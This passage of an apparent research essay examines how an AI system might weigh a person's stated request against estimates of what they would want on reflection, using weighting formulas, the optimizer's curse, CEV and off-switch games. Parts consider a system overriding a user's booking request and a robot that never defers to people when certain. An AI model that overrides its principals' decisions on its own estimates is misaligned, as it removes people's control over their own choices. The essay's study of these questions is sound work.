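The remaining test, pattern matching, is to check whether people behave the same way in a setting where that behaviour is definitely an error. In the choices without risk, people should have picked the plain sum over the formula half the time. Participants who had not filled in the tables beforehand picked it 64% of the time, and they took the fixed sum over a real lottery 76% of the time. If the same error explains both figures, the caution about lotteries is a mistake. The economist Ryan Oprea reached this conclusion from similar results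 in 2024, and argued that theories designed to explain such caution should not guide policy.

A financial adviser who relied on confidence ratings would treat a client's occasional gambles as the mistake, while one who relied on pattern matching would try to correct her caution. An adviser who only checked whether she understood her options would probably not try to change either the gambles or the caution.

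To investigate the tests themselves, Bernheim and colleagues then asked 600 new participants why they had been less than fully confident in their choices. For half of these lottery choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. People can be unsure whether a gamble will pay off without doubting that they were right to take it. A top-rated reason suggested a flawed decision, such as not understanding the options, for only 22% of these choices. That share rose to 38% when the question about confidence was more precise.

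Pattern matching had a different problem, because many people thought the riskless choices were lotteries. Among participants whose tables showed this confusion, 71% picked the plain sum, compared with 53% of the others. In another experiment, the researchers added a reminder in a red box that there was no risk. People then picked the plain sum 56% of the time, but their caution about real lotteries didn't change. Most of the resemblance therefore came from people treating the riskless choices as gambles, so it doesn't show that they were making a mistake about real gambles.

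Oprea has replied that people who fail comprehension questions may be inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, they should also be more cautious about real lotteries than those who pass, but Bernheim and colleagues found that people who had answered every question correctly were slightly more cautious.

They conclude that neither confidence ratings nor pattern matching, in their present form, can reliably catch what the check of understanding misses. This weakens the argument for tolerating false negatives, which relied on other tests to find them. The argument is still a good reason not to exclude choices on weak evidence, but an analyst who follows it will keep an unknown number of flawed choices.

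### How large the uncertainty is

Herweg and colleagues found about 240 clear violations, 70% of them intentional. With that many cases, the usual margin of error is about six percentage points, or somewhat more because one person can contribute several cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck's most comparable figure is 22%, the share of resolved conflicts in which people dropped the axiom. The 48-point gap between the two figures is about eight times the usual margin of error.

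The two experiments used different people, lotteries and definitions, so the gap does not come from the method of reflection alone. But Herweg and colleagues moved their own figures by about 30 points, without any change in people's answers, by excluding those who had not wanted the axiom at the start. A system that learned what people want on reflection from only one of these procedures would be far too confident, and testing thousands more people with the same procedure would make it even more overconfident.

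Better experiments can reduce some of this uncertainty. Bernheim and colleagues showed that one test had mostly been measuring confusion, and researchers can improve or discard tests like that. But better experiments may not resolve other disagreements. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a general rule, while Herweg and colleagues showed them what they might regret. Both are relevant to the choice, and it isn't obvious which should count for more. If nothing about the person determines which should count for more, there may be no single fact about what she would choose on reflection, even for a lottery worth a few dollars.

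It is hard to say how far these results apply to larger questions of value. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked lotteries that would produce violations, so their figures don't show how often people make mistakes in everyday life. The participants were mostly students or people recruited online, and they reconsidered for only minutes. The axioms also test only whether choices are consistent with each other, so a student could satisfy all of them and still be wrong about what she will enjoy at 70.

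A widower deciding whether to sell his house breaks no axiom whether he sells or keeps it, and his decision has no riskless version with a right answer to compare it against. But he knows his house and his family far better than most students know lotteries, and he has probably thought about them for much longer. So his considered view may be at least as stable as theirs, though it would be much harder to check.

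## Weighing actual preferences against estimates of idealized ones

A man asks an AI system to book him a week at a beach hotel. He came home bored from his last two beach holidays, and the system predicts from this that he would prefer a walking tour if he thought about those holidays first. He wants the booking made tonight and has gone to bed, so the system can't ask him to think about them. It therefore has to combine his request with a prediction that contradicts it, which can be done with a standard statistical method.

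Let θ be how much more he would value the hotel (A) than the tour (B) on reflection, in hundreds of dollars. If θ is 2, he would pay $200 more for the hotel, and if θ is negative, he would prefer the tour. The system cannot observe θ but has two pieces of evidence about it.

His actual preference is +4, because he says he would pay $400 more for the hotel. This figure is θ plus two errors. One is the gap between what he wants now and what he would want on reflection, which has variance τ². The other is measurement noise with variance σa², since he might give a slightly different figure tomorrow. Variance is the average squared error, so a variance of 9 means that errors are typically about 3, or $300.

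The system also has a model of his reflection, which predicts −6. This is θ plus an error with variance σm².

Suppose that the errors average out to zero and are independent of each other, and that the system starts with a flat prior, meaning that it has no other reason to expect one value of θ rather than another. It can then estimate θ with a weighted average that gives weight w to the model and 1 − w to his actual preference. The expected squared error of this average is

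w²σm² + (1 − w)²(τ² + σa²)

and the value of w that makes it smallest is

w = (τ² + σa²) / (τ² + σa² + σm²)

The model gets more weight if people's actual preferences tend to be far from their idealized ones, and less if the model is often wrong. The table shows the result for τ² = 9 and σa² = 1.

| Model's error variance (σm²) | Typical error | Weight on the model | Estimate of θ | Booking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
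| 25 | $500 | 0.29 | +1.1 | Hotel |
| 15 | $390 | 0.40 | 0 | Either |
| 4 | $200 | 0.71 | −3.1 | Tour |

The top row shows an evidential discount. The system's model predicts that he would prefer the tour, but the system books the hotel because the model is too noisy to outweigh what he said. The system is still trying to satisfy his idealized preference. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 67% chance that he would want the hotel after thinking about it.

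Clatterbuck and colleagues propose leaving deep preferences out because they are the hardest to elicit, which amounts to setting w at zero. The formula supports a low weight for something hard to estimate, but not zero. Even if the model's typical error were $1,000, the model would still get a weight of 0.09. That weight would rarely change the result against a preference of +4, but it could for someone who was almost indifferent.

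The noise in an actual preference also depends on how the system learned about it. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's real behaviour is a more valid guide to their attitudes to risk than their hypothetical choices are. If the same is true of holidays, the $400 should count for more if he paid that much extra last year than if he gave that figure in a survey.

### Counting the same uncertainty twice

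Suppose the model is fairly accurate, with an error variance of 4. A cautious designer might still object that 0.71 is a lot of weight for a guess about what someone would think in circumstances that never arose, and halve it to be safe. The estimate would then be +0.4, so the system would book the hotel.

But the weight is 0.71 rather than 1 because the model can be wrong, so halving it counts the same uncertainty twice. If the variances are right, there is about a 97% chance that the man would prefer the tour on reflection, and booking the hotel costs him about $310 on average.

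Halving the weight would be correct if the model's error variance were 18, which means a typical error of about $420 instead of $200. The designer may have good grounds for believing this, for example if the developers tested the model only on people who travel a lot and this man rarely does. In that case she should replace the 4 with 18 and use the formula unchanged.

Double counting can also happen when different teams build different parts of a system. Suppose one team combines the man's request with the model and passes on the result, −3.1, as "what he would want on reflection". A second team doesn't know that this figure already includes his request, so it averages the figure with his +4 using the same weights. The estimate rises to −1.1, and if a third team does the same, it becomes positive.

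In *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) work out when it makes sense to penalize a prediction for being uncertain, as an investor might avoid a volatile share. They consider a planner who wants to do what is best for someone but doesn't know which of that person's inconsistent choices reveal it. On the standard assumptions about choice under uncertainty, the planner should maximize the person's expected welfare. The planner then penalizes variance only if averse to risk in some particular measure of welfare, such as dollars, and there is always another measure in which the penalty disappears.

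A holiday worth $1,000 less than expected may hurt the man more than one worth $1,000 more would benefit him. If so, dollars are a poor measure of how much the outcomes matter to him, and the system should convert them into a better one. Adding a further penalty after the conversion would count the risk twice. Unequal stakes or an irreversible decision might justify extra caution, but the size of the model's error alone does not.

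### Where the assumptions can fail

The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the errors in the man's actual preference. That is doubtful if the developers built the model from the same behaviour. *Merely means paternalist* discusses a proposal of this kind for choices that involve risk. An analyst measures how much a person values different outcomes by fitting her choices with prospect theory, which describes how people treat losses and probabilities in practice. The analyst then uses those values to work out what the person would choose without the distortions. If she was distracted when she made the original choices, any resulting mistakes will carry over into her "debiased" preferences.

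If the two errors have covariance c, which measures how far they move together, the best weight on the model becomes

w = (τ² + σa² − c) / (τ² + σa² + σm² − 2c)

Suppose the correlation between the errors is 0.5. The weight on the noisy model falls from 0.29 to 0.11, but the weight on the accurate model rises from 0.71 to 0.89. Shared errors therefore reduce the weight on the less accurate source, which may be what people say, because that source mostly repeats the other's mistakes and adds its own. They also leave the system less certain, since averaging cannot remove an error that both sources share. In the extreme case where the model just copies the man's past choices and adds noise, its weight should be zero.

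A model can also be biased, meaning its errors don't average out to zero. Suppose its designers love walking, and it overrates walking tours by $300 for everyone. If this bias is known, the system can correct the prediction from −6 to −3, and the estimate with the accurate model becomes −1.0. If a bias of about that size is only suspected, and its direction is unknown, the system can add 9 to the model's error variance. This lowers the weight on the model to 0.43 and makes the estimate −0.3, almost a tie.

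This treats the bias properly for one booking, but over a million bookings random errors tend to cancel, while a bias steers everyone in the same direction. The risk is greatest where a designer's own values can influence the estimate, as with Thoma's economists who assume that people really want the healthier food. Actual preferences can also be biased. If nearly everyone overestimates how much they will enjoy lying on a beach, the system should correct for that before it takes the average.

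A misjudged σm² is probably the most common problem. A system that assumes a variance of 4 when the true value is 25 will book the tour with 97% confidence, when a correct calculation would favour the hotel. Developers can partly check for this. If the assumed variances are right, the squared difference between the two sources should average 14 over many users. If it averages 35 instead, the model's errors could be larger than assumed, or the gap between what people want now and what they would want on reflection could be. The first explanation would lower the weight on the model, while the second would raise it.

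To tell them apart, developers need to compare the model's predictions with the conclusions some people reach when they actually reflect. Developers should also include the disagreement between reasonable ways of reflecting in their estimate of the uncertainty. The experiments on reconsidered choices show that this disagreement can be large.

The gap between actual and idealized preferences varies from choice to choice. Someone who orders his usual coffee is unlikely to change his mind on reflection, but someone choosing a mortgage at the end of a long day might. In the table, only the gap changes; the +4 and −6 stay the same.

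| Typical gap | Weight on a noisy model (σm² = 25) | Estimate | Weight on an accurate model (σm² = 4) | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 (τ² = 1) | 0.07 | +3.3 | 0.33 | +0.7 |
| $300 (τ² = 9) | 0.29 | +1.1 | 0.71 | −3.1 |
| $500 (τ² = 25) | 0.51 | −1.1 | 0.87 | −4.7 |

The system should follow his request when the gap is small, even if it has the accurate model, and overturn it when the gap is large, even if it has only the noisy one. A system that used the average gap for every decision would interfere too much with familiar choices and too little with the ones people are most likely to regret. So a fixed discount on idealized preferences cannot be right for every decision.

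### The optimizer's curse

So far the system has compared only two holidays. In practice it might predict how much the user would value each of thousands and suggest the best. This creates a problem that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes for business decisions. Even if none of the estimates is biased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than predicted, because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high.

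Suppose three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 too high on average. This overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculate that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the top estimate is 0.54 too high on average and belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The overestimate grows with the number of options, and with 30 equally good ones it averages about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

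Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are. This is called shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If the true values of the options have variance s² and the estimates have error variance σm², the system should multiply each estimate's distance from the average by s²/(s² + σm²).

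Suppose a woman asks for the lakeside cottage where she has stayed five times, and the system has good evidence that, even on reflection, she would value it at $600 more than an average holiday. The system also considers 30 places she has never been to. Their true values to her vary by about $300 (s² = 9, in units of $100), and the model's errors are typically $500 (σm² = 25). The highest of the 30 predictions will be about $1,190 above average. A system that took this prediction at face value would treat her choice as a $590 mistake. Multiplying the prediction by the correct factor, 9/34, gives about $315 above average, so the cottage is the better choice.

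If the estimates are all equally reliable and have the same prior, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the system still ranks the same new place first of the 30. The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others, as with the cottage. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, but each contains 45 coins. Another commenter, on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general result that when reliability varies enough between options, picking the highest estimate can predictably lead to the wrong choice.

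A system that compares requests with idealized preferences will probably face this problem often, because it may have good evidence about the familiar thing a person asked for but only weak predictions about hundreds of alternatives. Unless it shrinks those predictions, it will keep concluding that people would "really" prefer something else, and more often as it considers more alternatives. This is a good reason to discount raw estimates of idealized preferences, but shrinking them already applies that discount.

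Several readers of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* ask where the prior should come from. One answer is to estimate it from the predictions. If 30 predictions have a variance of 34, and tests of the model show an error variance (σm²) of 25, the true values probably have a variance of about 9. Statisticians call this hierarchical modelling. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper a year later. But the method depends on knowing the error variance, so a developer who is too confident in the model will shrink its predictions too little.

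### Defaults and the missing variance

A system can estimate measurement noise fairly easily by asking the same question twice. The gap between actual and idealized preferences is much harder to estimate, and choices alone may provide no information about it. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) use the example of pensions to show how much can depend on this gap.

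Many employees stay with whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default. Goldin and Reck describe this with an as-if cost of opting out, γ. An employee switches to her favourite rate only if it is better for her than the default by more than γ. Opting out lowers her welfare by πγ, where π is the share of the as-if cost that is real. If she stays with the default because choosing a rate takes real effort, π could be 1. If she never noticed that she had a choice, π is 0. If she is impatient and gives too much weight to the effort of doing paperwork today, π is between 0 and 1. We can infer γ from her choices but not π, because she behaves the same way whatever π is.

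The rest of the as-if cost, (1 − π)γ, is a mistake, and it is the gap between her actual and idealized reluctance to opt out. Unlike the gap in the holiday example, it always goes in the same direction. It also varies widely between people. Goldin and Reck estimate that 40% of employees at the firm they studied have no as-if cost, while for a tenth it is more than 15% of annual pay. The average for someone on the median salary of $40,000 is $2,028.

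This firm adds 50 cents to every dollar that employees contribute, up to 6% of their pay. Goldin and Reck compare a 6% default with requiring every new employee to choose a rate. Requiring a choice is better if π is below 0.08, which means that the real cost of choosing is less than $162. They suspect it is, because at the median wage of $19 an hour, choosing a rate would have to take more than eight hours to cost that much.

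They also point out that requiring a choice is riskier. It costs employees between nothing and 4.4% of annual pay, depending on π, compared with an ideal world in which everyone gets their favourite rate without effort. The 6% default costs between 0.4% and 0.5% whatever π is. If every value of π from 0 to 1 is equally likely, requiring a choice costs 2.3% on average and the default costs 0.4%.

Uncertainty therefore favours the default here, and so favours taking people's reluctance to opt out at face value. This requires no extra discount, because the averages already account for the size of the loss from each error. But the result depends on treating all values of π as equally likely, which gives only an 8% chance to the range that Goldin and Reck find most plausible. A planner who is 95% sure that the as-if cost is entirely a mistake, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is entirely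 real, should expect to lose about 0.2% of employees' pay by requiring a choice and 0.4% with the default, so she should require a choice. If she is only 90% sure, the two policies are about equally good. Her decision should therefore depend on how likely she thinks the high values of π are, not simply on the fact that she doesn't know π.

The calculation also assumes that employees who choose a rate choose well. Goldin and Reck cite estimates that anywhere from under 50% to over 80% of people save the right amount for retirement. If employees who choose for themselves save about 7% too little on average, requiring a choice is no longer the best policy for any value of π. Correcting people's inertia can therefore make them worse off if it exposes them to another mistake.

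A researcher might learn about the gap from people who make the same choice whatever the default is. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that plausible assumptions allow an analyst to identify these people's preferences, at least in part. To extend the results to everyone else, the analyst must know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to how a choice is presented. For example, employees who always opt out of a low default savings rate may be unusually keen savers, and so a poor guide to what the others would want.

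### What the weights leave open

The calculation for the holiday took it for granted that the system should aim at θ, the man's idealized preference. Suppose it should aim instead at what he wants now, apart from the noise in how he expresses it. The model still provides a little evidence about this, because what people would want on reflection is related to what they want now. But the gap now counts as part of the model's error, and the weight on the model becomes

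w = σa² / (σa² + τ² + σm²)

With the accurate model, this is 0.07, and the estimate is +3.3. The evidence and the variances are the same as before, but the system should now book the hotel instead of the tour. No amount of data about the man can show which calculation to use, because both are correct answers to different questions. Someone who prefers the hotel calculation because idealized preferences are uncertain has changed what the system is estimating rather than discounted the original estimate.

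Naik and Reck find a similar limit in their framework, where the planner gives a weight to each set of choices that might reveal what is good for someone. The weights can be probabilities, if the planner is unsure which choices reveal this, or moral judgements about how much each set should count. Researchers have several ways of setting the weights, but Naik and Reck argue that all of them rely on normative judgements that nobody can test. One way is to treat experts' choices as showing what other people would choose if they were unbiased. For holidays, that might mean using experienced travellers' choices as a guide to what the man would want if he knew more. This assumes that they differ from him only in experience, but they may travel so much because they like different things.

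The formula also works only if both preferences are measured on the same scale. Reflection might change how much the man cares about money, so $600 might then mean less to him than $400 does now. Naik and Reck think that comparing one person's welfare from different points of view is as hard as comparing the welfare of different people, and they do not claim to have solved either problem.

The formula also cannot account for a person's authority over their own choices. If the man is entitled to choose his own holiday, the system should book the hotel even when the best estimate of θ is −3.1.

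## Extra caution about acting on uncertain idealizations

The weighted average for the holiday booking already gives less weight to a noisy estimate of what someone would want on reflection. A cautionary discount would reduce that weight further. The most explicit proposal for such a discount is in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, which concerns an AI system so powerful that people might never be able to undo its errors.

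Yudkowsky wanted this system to serve humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He expected the system's estimate of this volition to be imperfect, and he named three quantities that should limit how far the system acts on it.

### Spread, muddle and distance

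Spread is unpredictability. For example, someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, someone might not want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if his hatred faded. At a long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible.

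According to Yudkowsky, all three should weaken "do this" faster than they weaken "don't do that". If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, he thinks that might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where people's volition is unpredictable, the system should leave options open and wait for them to decide. If the uncertainty becomes too great, it should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

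The 30% may reflect ignorance, where the system can't work out what the man would want, or indeterminacy, where nothing has settled it yet. Leaving options open makes sense in both cases, because by tomorrow the man will know whether he wants a banana.

Yudkowsky's later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the idea of acting only where extrapolated wishes agree. The system should stop an AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people would not agree about them. Even someone with circular preferences about toppings can choose their own, while the system makes sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Yudkowsky also says that nobody should attempt coherent extrapolated volition with their first advanced AI, which should have a more limited task.

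### Why a warning might deserve more trust than a plan

The argument for treating "do this" and "don't do that" differently goes roughly as follows.

1. The further an idealization takes people from who they are now, the less reliable any estimate of it is.
2. Some mistakes are irreversible, so learning more later does not help.
3. A mistaken plan usually costs more than a mistaken veto, because a plan commits people to a narrow range of futures, while a veto only rules a narrow range out.
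4. So as an idealization becomes more distant, it should lose its power to justify plans sooner than its power to justify vetoes.

The first premise is plausible. The post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* supports it with the example of a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian, whose day-to-day treatment of people is hard to predict from their ideologies. But if each could redesign the universe, each would create a world that the others would consider hell. One reply is that extrapolation would reduce these differences, because people would be judging concrete situations they might live in rather than abstract ideals. That may be true of some disagreements, but a system's predictions about redesigned universes would still be harder to check than its predictions about everyday choices.

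The second premise is a reason to be especially careful in unfamiliar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts normally in situations similar to ones it has already asked a mentor about, and asks for help in the rest. It is designed to avoid irreversible damage nearly as well as the mentor does. A system that estimates idealized preferences could follow a similar rule and act alone only on the kinds of estimates it has already checked with people.

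The third premise is the most doubtful, because refusing is also an act. Suppose people are starving and the cheesecakes are the only food left. Eating a cheesecake destroys it, so a veto from incomprehensible future selves would keep people from food they urgently need. Yudkowsky could answer that his distinction concerns how many futures a decision rules out, not whether the system acts. But a veto that rules out very few futures can still rule out every future in which people survive.

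The rule also favours the status quo. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000, and thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. If a system gives less weight to any plan that people would find hard to accept now, it protects their prejudices as well as their reasonable doubts. Before he published the essay, Yudkowsky worried about a version of this problem, that his rules would create too much inertia. He decided that they might suit a good future society but should not necessarily be part of the system's starting point.

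Vetoes can create another problem. The restatement lets a small group block something it strongly opposes, so vegans, for example, could protect animals. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of setting up the bargaining, in which any participant might become dictator if talks fail. A few people who truly wanted everyone else to suffer could then demand almost anything in return for not causing that suffering.

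Other critics object to idealized preferences as the target. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) agrees that caution is prudent but rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI system must help it discover. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) adds that the extrapolated ideal still takes precedence over what people actually value, however cautiously the system proceeds. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts an idealized target but adds limits, such as honesty, that no idealized wish can override. A system with these limits would not deceive people for their own good, even if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve. The limits apply however certain the system is, so they are not a discount for uncertainty.

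### The box of letters

The first three premises do not obviously call for a cautionary discount. If distant estimates are less reliable, an evidential discount already accounts for that, and if irreversible mistakes are worse, they already count for more in the expected value of acting.

Suppose a woman is clearing her father's flat while he is in hospital. He asked her to keep his old letters, but she is 70% sure that he would want them gone if he thought it over. Keeping them is worth 0. Shredding them is worth +10 if she is right and −20 if she is wrong, so its expected value is +1.

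If she counts losses double, shredding is worth −5, so she keeps the letters. This extra caution changes her decision only if she is between 67% and 80% sure. Below that range she would keep the letters anyway, and above it she would shred them even with losses doubled.

She could also phone him, explain why she thinks he would be happier without the letters, and ask. Suppose the call upsets him a little, which counts as −1. If his answer is always right about what he would want on reflection, asking has an expected value of 6, since she gets the +10 in 70% of cases and never the −20. If he is right 80% of the time, the expected value is 3.4. In both cases, asking is better than keeping or shredding the letters, if he is well enough to answer.

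If he isn't, she could store the box out of his sight. Suppose this is worth +8 if he would want the letters gone and −1 if he would miss them. The average is +5.3, much better than shredding. She can see this by listing all her options, without applying a cautionary discount.

Another problem with doubling losses is that the result depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose she instead compares each outcome with the best she could have done. Keeping the letters then loses 10 if he would want them gone, and shredding them loses 20 if he wouldn't. The average losses are 7 and 6, so shredding is still better by 1. Doubling the losses makes them 14 and 12, and shredding is better by 2. The earlier calculation favoured keeping the letters because it treated his present situation as zero, even though reading them upsets him.

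The argument for extra caution is stronger if she doesn't trust her own 70%. People who have never tested their predictions are often overconfident, and a system's error estimates may be poor for exactly the distant idealizations that worried Yudkowsky. Ideally its designers would correct those estimates, but if they lack the data, requiring more confidence for drastic acts may be a reasonable substitute.

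### Letting the person decide

Assistance games model this kind of situation mathematically. A person and a machine share a payoff that depends on a goal only the person knows. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide whether to stop it. If she allows exactly the plans that are good for her, the robot never does worse by letting her decide, and it does better on average when it is unsure whether the plan is good.

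Before subtracting the cost of the call, asking a father who is always right is worth 7, 6 more than shredding the letters at once. His daughter should therefore call unless she is less than 10% or more than 95% sure that he would want them gone. If he is right only 80% of the time, she should call only if she is between about 42% and 83% sure. As an extreme case of an unreliable answer, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

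The game assumes that people's decisions reflect the payoff, more or less accurately. That is a strong assumption if the payoff depends on idealized preferences, because people answer based on their actual ones. If the daughter only asks whether her father still wants the letters, he will probably repeat his instruction, which she has already taken into account in her 70%. Calling would then reduce the payoff by 1, and she would learn nothing new. To learn something, she has to give him a reason to reconsider.

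Waiting for approval can also be a mistake when each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. The right code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (−1), but new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5). Even if the user is perfectly rational, an assistant that always waits for approval can average at most 1, while one that runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code averages 1.75.

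This problem disappears if the assistant can share all its information with the user, because she can then make the decision herself. So a system that predicts a user would change her mind on reflection should explain why, rather than just ask for a yes or no.

The system must also interpret the answer properly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape she wants, the next block must go at the side, while for the other it could go at the side or on top. If the robot interprets her moves as if she were building alone, a block at the side can at most double the odds it gives to the shape she wants. If it was already more than two-thirds sure of the other shape, nothing she does on that turn can stop it from building the wrong one. A robot that expects her to use her move as a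 signal infers the right shape from that one block.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows why the system needs to track its uncertainty. If people sometimes choose wrongly, a robot that is certain of their preferences never gains by deferring to them. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did.

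Benavoli and colleagues also prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may answer differently each time. A system could then wrongly conclude that her judgement is poor and defer to her less. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If the father has no utility function, his answer can still settle what happens to the letters.

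Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the effect of making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which designers might do to make it defer more. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful to the person, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

People seem to ask for roughly the right reasons. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with about 240 people and found that they were more likely to ask for clarification when they were unsure what someone wanted and when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, they were more likely to ask before breaking down a door with a sledgehammer than before opening a kitchen cabinet. Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this by expected regret, which is how much a person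 can expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. If the daughter shreds the letters without asking, her expected regret is 6, the same as the gain from asking a father who is always right.

Language models are much less consistent. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that could either answer quiz questions themselves or give up points to consult an expert. At the largest deduction, even a correct answer from the expert scored less than a model's own wrong answer, but the models still consulted the expert between 21% and 94% of the time. In a separate task, a simple external rule that compared expected scores did better than the models' own decisions about when to ask. These were factual questions, so models may behave differently when they ask people about their preferences.

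### Expected value, ambiguity and the worst case

Another way to be cautious, besides doubling losses, is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. The daughter might put the chance that her father would want the letters gone between 60% and 80%, and judge each option by its lowest average value in that range. Or she might judge each option only by its worst possible outcome. The table shows the value of each option under these rules, assuming that his answer is right 80% of the time.

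| Rule | Keep | Shred | Ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 0 | +1 | +3.4 |
| Losses count double (except the cost of the call) | 0 | −5 | +2.2 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 0 | −2 | +2.2 |
| Worst case | 0 | −20 | −21 |

Only the worst-case rule forbids her from asking her father. He might wrongly agree to shred the letters, and the call would also have upset him. The rule would forbid shredding even if she were 99.9% sure. But it does not always favour doing what people ask. It would require her to override him if there were any chance that keeping the letters would do him more than 21 units of harm.

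Benavoli and colleagues find a similar effect of pessimism. In one version of their model, a person who can't tell two options apart may end up with either, so deferring to her has two possible values. A robot that uses the lower value needs a stronger reason to defer than one that uses the higher value.

Ambiguity aversion is easier to defend, especially if the range reflects disagreement between reasonable idealization procedures. A single figure of 70% would then be more precise than the daughter can justify. But her result again depends on treating the present situation as zero. If she compares each outcome with the best she could have done, keeping and shredding both have a lowest value of −8, so the rule no longer favours either. Shredding is better if the chance is 80% and worse if it is 60%. If she can't ask him or store the box, she needs some other reason to keep the letters, such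 as his instruction to do so.

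## Whether a person's own say counts apart from its accuracy

The father's instruction to keep his letters may count for something because the letters are his, even if it is a poor guide to what he would want on reflection. To test whether this is a separate reason, suppose his daughter could learn from an infallible source that he would want them destroyed after thinking it over. She would then have no noisy estimate to discount and no mistaken idealization to guard against. If it would still be wrong to shred the letters, the reason must be his authority over them.

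The source has to report what the father would, on reflection, want his daughter to do, not just whether he would rather be without the letters. He might prefer to be without them but still not want her to destroy them behind his back. In that case, both his actual and his idealized preferences are for her to leave them alone. The certainty test separates the authority of his say from its accuracy only if, on reflection, he would want her to go ahead despite what he told her. He should also know the relevant facts. When Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it holds the diamond, he has not decided to go without a diamond, so offering him box B does not overrule any such decision.

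People's reactions to imaginary certainty may be unreliable because nobody has it in real life, but doctors sometimes come close. A surgeon may be almost sure that a patient who refuses an operation would agree to it if she were less frightened. If she understands the risks and still refuses, he is not allowed to operate. If she is unconscious and has left no instructions, he can act on his best guess about what she would want. Doctors can rely on hypothetical consent when a patient has made no decision, but they can't use it to override a decision she has made.

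### Arguments that depend on uncertainty

Many arguments for respecting people's choices depend on uncertainty about what those people would want if their errors were corrected. Infante and colleagues distinguish three objections to policies that serve corrected preferences: such preferences may be hard to discover, they may not exist, and serving them may fail to respect people's autonomy. If an infallible source could report what someone would want, only the autonomy objection would remain.

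Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, develop the objection about discovery. They criticize policies meant to help people do better by their own standards, such as taxes on fatty food, automatic enrolment in savings plans and cooling-off periods for purchases. They model their argument on Friedrich Hayek's criticism of central planning. A planner who knew everyone's preferences, resources and technology could design an efficient economy, but that knowledge exists only in pieces scattered among individuals.

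Rizzo and Whitman list six things a paternalist has to know. Suppose an AI assistant wants to stop a woman from shopping online late at night. It would need to know

- what she really wants;
- how impulsive she is;
- what she already does about it, such as leaving her bank card downstairs;
- whether another bias, such as excessive thrift, offsets her impulsiveness;
- whether she would drop her own precautions once the assistant took over;
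- how she differs from other users.

Without this knowledge, the assistant could easily make her decisions worse. Rizzo and Whitman add that policymakers who can't find out what people want tend to substitute their own preferences.

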